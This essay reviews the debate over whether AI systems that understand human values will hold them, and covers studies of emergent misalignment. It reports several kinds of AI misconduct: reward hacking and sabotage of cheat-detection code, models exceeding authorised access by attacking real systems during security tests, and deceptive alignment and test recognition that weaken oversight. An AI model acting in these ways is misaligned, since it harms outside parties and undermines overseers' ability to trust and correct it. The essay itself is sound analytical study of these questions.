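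He then asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike would destroy the world. The commenter Vaniver answered "probably yes", because being a good neighbour doesn't make someone a good judge or general, and people have thought very little about how to be a good "god-emperor". Another commenter said he would settle for an AI that accepted human correction, built technology for scanning and emulating brains, and then shut itself down. Such an AI would need no new moral philosophy, so Soares's objection applies less to it. The commenter still thought it would be hard to build, partly because training an AI to be highly competent works against training it to accept correction.

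### Two predictions

Barnett predicted that AI systems would soon tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as humans do, and offered to bet on it. The evidence on everyday advice favours him. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate GPT-4o's advice against that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But they were judging how good the advice seemed, and developers train chatbots to do something close to seeming good.

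Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) got less favourable results in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When breaking a moral rule would produce better consequences, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. In a second study, with 474 participants, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people didn't, so rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. A third study, with 491 participants, found the same problems in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

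The reversals are a particular problem for Barnett's proposal, because a function that rates outcomes should give the same outcome the same rating however the question is worded. The researchers traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so better training might remove them. Both papers tested models from 2024 or earlier, and neither involved an AI searching for outcomes the model would rate highly.

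Soares made his prediction after Barnett asked him to name something the next models would be unable to do. He imagined a model trained only on text up to 1990, and said he didn't expect it to come up with CEV or a similar indirect proposal if someone asked it what superintelligent machines should do. Nobody seems to have published an attempt at this test, which would require training a capable model from scratch without most of the text that exists in digital form.

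The result would also be hard to interpret. Philosophers such as Peter Railton had argued by the 1980s that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed and rational, so a model could produce most of CEV by applying an existing idea to machines. Soares himself called the test only tangential. Even a model that identified the need for indirection might be a poor target to give a superintelligence.

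### Barnett's restatement

A year later, Barnett stood by the content of his post but regretted its careless wording and thought he had been wrong to reply in MIRI's terms. He restated his point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, he wrote, many people concerned with AI safety expected that builders would give a general AI a specific goal and that it would follow the goal rigidly to its logical extreme. If told to make as many paperclips as it could, it would do so without regard for anything else the user wanted. Language models typically don't behave like this. They not only understand what the user meant but also carry it out.

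This is largely right as a description of how language models handle ordinary requests, though there are exceptions, such as a model that one commenter said kept producing rhymes when asked for a poem without them. The restatement doesn't settle what would happen under much greater optimisation pressure. Barnett had already pressed Yudkowsky to say at what level of capability the misreadings should begin. He asked whether it would count against Yudkowsky's theory if a model performed long computer-based tasks as well as a 99th-percentile human, generally followed instructions as intended, and let people shut it down or change its weights. If that wouldn't count, the theory makes no prediction about systems up to that level, so their good behaviour can't confirm or refute it.

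## Yudkowsky and Bensinger's reply that knowing values is not holding them

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that GPT-4's grasp of ethics was progress on the easy side of a divide between an AI's predictive model and its preferences, which he placed on the hard side. The predictive model is everything the AI represents about the world, including what people would approve of, while its preferences are what its actions are actually directed at. He wrote that he had never expected, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would have trouble with the easy side.

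On this account, getting an AI to hold human values is the hard part, and the complexity of those values makes it harder. Yudkowsky used 13,333 bits as a stand-in for human values. If engineers could instil each bit correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, they would get every bit right about once in 600,000 attempts. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and experiments since 2025 suggest that training often moves many values together.

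Yudkowsky compared a better predictive model to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect one soon. The comparison is loaded, since physics rules out perpetual motion but nobody has shown that instilling preferences is impossible.

He did think it was a small gain that language models had become central to AI, because developers might find a way to make readable English sentences an essential part of how an AI thinks. He thought the success of deep learning was a much larger loss, because nobody understands how the networks arrive at their outputs. One commenter objected that a network isn't a black box, since developers can read and change every number in it. Another answered that access to the numbers is different from understanding them.

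### Why reality "bites back"

Bensinger explained why training should correct an AI's beliefs much more reliably than its values. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about astrophysics and economics too, and its failed predictions give training something to correct. Reality, as he put it, "bites back" against false beliefs. But an AI that cares less about human welfare can predict an eclipse just as well as one that cares more, so success at prediction puts no pressure on what it cares about.

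Builders can therefore get an accurate picture of the world economy into an AI by giving it good habits of reasoning and some basic facts, and letting it work out the rest. They have no similar shortcut for making it want the economy to be in some particular complicated state, so they would have to aim at that preference directly.

Bensinger's example is an AI meant to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose that during training it instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, along with the belief that making diamond will serve that goal. It makes as much diamond as an AI with the intended goal would, so training doesn't favour one over the other. Or suppose that partway through training the AI comes to value carbon atoms. Bensinger sees nothing that would then lead it to value diamond specifically, and he thinks the same is true of an AI with half of human values.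 Abilities are different, because an AI with half of them will tend to want the rest. Trainers also can't penalise an AI for destroying the world, because they would be dead.

This part of the reply connects with the fragility of value. If an AI that had acquired some human values tended to acquire the rest, one that failed to acquire boredom or sympathy early in training would usually do so later.

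The commenter 1a3orn replied that training can correct whatever the trainers choose to penalise. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as directly as it penalises a false belief. 1a3orn also argued that an AI with half of human values would tend to learn the rest, because feedback becomes more detailed as its mistakes get smaller. For example, an AI that has learned never to lie, but not that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will get that case wrong and be corrected.

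1a3orn's point holds for conduct that trainers see and can judge, but it doesn't apply to the pi-calculating AI, which behaves faultlessly during training. Bensinger shows that such an AI would survive training, but not that training is likely to produce one.

### Can a language model only predict?

Several commenters doubted that prediction and preference are separate in a language model. When GPT-4 predicts what a helpful assistant would write next, it also writes the helpful answer. One pointed out that OpenAI researchers built a reward model by adding a new output layer to a language model, so the network that scores answers starts with everything the language model had learned. Another thought that children acquire morals in a similar way, by predicting how others will react and using those predictions to guide what they do.

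Another commenter asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences without having any. The best answer used the example of a model asked for a dangerous recipe. The model's reply depends largely on whether its first word is "Here" or "Sorry", so whatever motivates that choice has to fit into a single pass through the network. That leaves little room for anything like the way a person weighs reasons. This objection is much weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

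Bensinger compared GPT-4 to a stranger on the phone to distinguish having an answer from being disposed to act on it. He added that calling a moral philosopher would work no better. His critics replied that a person on the phone is slower than the AI, lacks the context for its decisions and can't advise on every one of them, whereas a language model's knowledge of values is in the same network that makes the plans. These differences affect the quality of the advice, but they don't settle whether the plans depend on it, even when the knowledge and the planning share a network.

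A related proposal is to point a model at concepts it already has. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't want to put a language model's picture of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence anyway. He would rather instil corrigibility (accepting correction from people) or a disposition to affect the world little, and he thought training data lacked these because humans don't have such values. A commenter replied that people write about both, so a model can learn the concepts. That seems right, but a model that imitates text mostly picks up the dispositions its writers have, rather than those they only discuss.

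One commenter who agreed with MIRI dropped the sharp division between knowing values and holding them. He thought current language models do care about human preferences, and that the difficulty is making powerful AIs care *robustly*. That means caring about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, generalising correctly to new situations and continuing to care under much greater optimisation pressure. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their rules) without separate filters. This version of the reply is better than Yudkowsky's because experiments on existing models can provide evidence for or against it.

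### Simple compared with what?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, supplied a reason missing from Bensinger's argument for why training might select the wrong goal. He assumes that training tends to find the simplest system that fits the data. Once a network has a rich model of the world, it can encode a goal as a short pointer to something in that model. Better models shorten the pointers to both human values and rival goals, and Hubinger thinks only their relative lengths matter.

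Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits to point to, a rival takes 30, and each extra bit halves a goal's chances. The rival is then 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as the intended goal. If a better world model cuts the figures to 20 and 10, the intended goal becomes much easier to point to, but the rival is still 1,024 times as likely.

The intended goal may also have many rivals, because an AI with almost any long-term goal could be deceptively aligned, a case Grace excluded from her argument. Even if each of these goals is unlikely, together they could be far more probable than the intended one. Hubinger saw some good news in the success of language models, which suggests that pure prediction is a fairly simple objective, but he thought it unclear whether it is simpler than a deceptive goal.

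The argument depends on the pointers shrinking by similar amounts, and they may not. People write far more about kindness and promises than about filling the universe with digits of pi. If training on that writing cut the 40 bits to 12 and the 30 to 10, the rival's advantage would fall from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 4. No one has measured these lengths in a real network. Hubinger himself noted that the order in which a network learns things can affect the result, so simplicity may not determine it.

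Hubinger later judged existing systems more favourably than his argument might suggest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025, posted as evhub), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably pick Claude. This contrasts sharply with Soares's expectation that small flaws in a model's picture of human philosophy would compound. But Hubinger wrote the essay to explain why he remained very worried about future models.

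### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training doesn't give an AI the preferences its designers ask for, much as natural selection favoured reproduction and produced humans who like ice cream. In their view, a mature AI's preferences would be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They discount friendly chatbots as evidence, because companies trained them until they sounded friendly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

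Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. The company builds simulated work environments for training AI agents and aims to automate the whole economy, so the authors have a commercial interest in the answer. They first object to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can adjust only a genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like a person's own learning, whose results are often predictable. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

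This is a good reason to distrust the ice cream example as a forecast. It is a weaker reply to Bensinger's diamond case, since control over every connection doesn't help trainers choose between two networks whose observed behavior is identical.

Barnett and his co-authors also apply the book's argument about chatbots to a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plot to poison the office, but nobody suspects such a plot without specific evidence. The comparison would be closer if the coworker's employer had spent months rewarding them for seeming generous, and if people knew less about coworkers in general. Most of people's trust in one another comes from long experience of other humans.

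The book's online appendix lists cases of AI misconduct, including blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and distinctly human. They are right that antisemitism and blackmail are poor evidence of an alien mind. But a superintelligence with human vices would still be worrying, and one reader of the essay said that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

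Barnett and colleagues' strongest complaint is that the theory fits every observation. Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied that there is a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to defeat humanity, and "after", when every safeguard has to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances and people can still correct mistakes. They give the example of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. During such a period, people could test how AIs' preferences change as the systems grow stronger, but only if the systems' faults are visible while they can still be fixed.

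In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes forecasts more specifically that an AI that gets its competence mainly from reinforcement learning will be ruthless unless someone designs its rewards very well. He attributes much of language models' good conduct to imitation. A network trained to predict human text will produce human-like text when run, so it copies what people do without needing a reason to do it. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens whatever earns reward, including methods no decent person would use. Byrnes is mainly concerned about future AI that works more like a brain, but his argument also bears on language models as developers add more reinforcement learning to them.

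### Values that move together

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" give the best evidence on whether values are linked. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, including statements that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

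That control suggests that the model had learned something about the character of an assistant who would secretly write bad code, as well as how to write it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found an internal feature, associated with toxic characters, that strongly influenced this behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples made the model behave well again.

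These results count against Bensinger's claim that having half of human values does nothing to push a system towards the rest. In these models, changing one kind of conduct changes others too, so errors don't affect each bit separately, as they did in the 13,333-bit calculation. This link could help developers, since a little good training also seems to spread widely. But it also makes good conduct easy to lose. A few thousand bad examples were enough, and nobody would have guessed from the code alone what else would change.

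Reinforcement learning can set off the same process. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked, and it learned to cheat. In a separate test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating 12 per cent of the time, though it had not been trained to do so. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misconduct by at least 75 per cent, even though it still cheated. This partly supports Byrnes, since rewarding cheating weakened good behaviour the model had learned by imitation. But the remedy worked by changing what cheating meant to the model, which would have made no difference to a system that simply pursued reward.

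### Knowing and acting in the 2026 incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In July the company had said that the models apparently mistook the real targets for part of a simulation. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

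Claude Mythos 5 worried the researchers most. They took each piece of evidence from its case and showed it in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly read the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its steps. The researchers then replayed parts of two cases with edited evidence or instructions.

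| Model | What researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before committing to its plan | Stronger signs that the target was real | It said the target might be real in 88 per cent of replays, up from 11; harmful action stayed at about 45 per cent |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was real | It never continued by the original route; in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
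| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before it acted | It stopped in 90 per cent of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40 per cent |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | It engaged the target in about 69 per cent |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was a real business | About 67 per cent |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target forbidding access | About 23 per cent, mostly reading only |
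| Opus 4.7 | A direct instruction that access was prohibited | None |

The top row of the table is close to what Yudkowsky and Bensinger describe, because better information changed what the model said about the world but not what it did. The other rows fit their account less well. A model indifferent to real victims would have ignored the flat statement too, unless it was only following what looked like a rule. Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, and learning that it lacked permission changed its behaviour. These models seem to have some preference against unauthorised harm, but it gives way easily when they are absorbed in a task.

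Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to hide what the models had done and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so the incidents are not cases of an AI pursuing alien ends. They are not simple misunderstandings either, because Mythos 5 sometimes acknowledged that real-world harm was possible. When the researchers paused it and asked, it did so in 13 per cent of answers, and in 27 per cent when they told it that nobody monitoring the test would read its reply.

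The methods have limits that matter for the argument about preferences. A model's written reasoning may leave out what drives it, and its answers changed with the wording of the question. The replays began partway through a run, so some of the misconduct may have come from copying earlier steps. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words gave weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The company gives this evidence little weight because such tools can produce made-up explanations.

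In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and adding training aimed at good conduct reduced it. This is some evidence against the idea that models steadily become more ruthless, though Anthropic found no single cause for the original problem and had not detected it in tests before release.

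A month earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had made the broader claim that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of what they prefer.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined that case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training,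 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because Jurkovic and colleagues had no access to the models for this review, it can't show what the models prefer. But even after reading the company's fullest case, these outside reviewers did not base their reassurance on the models having good values.
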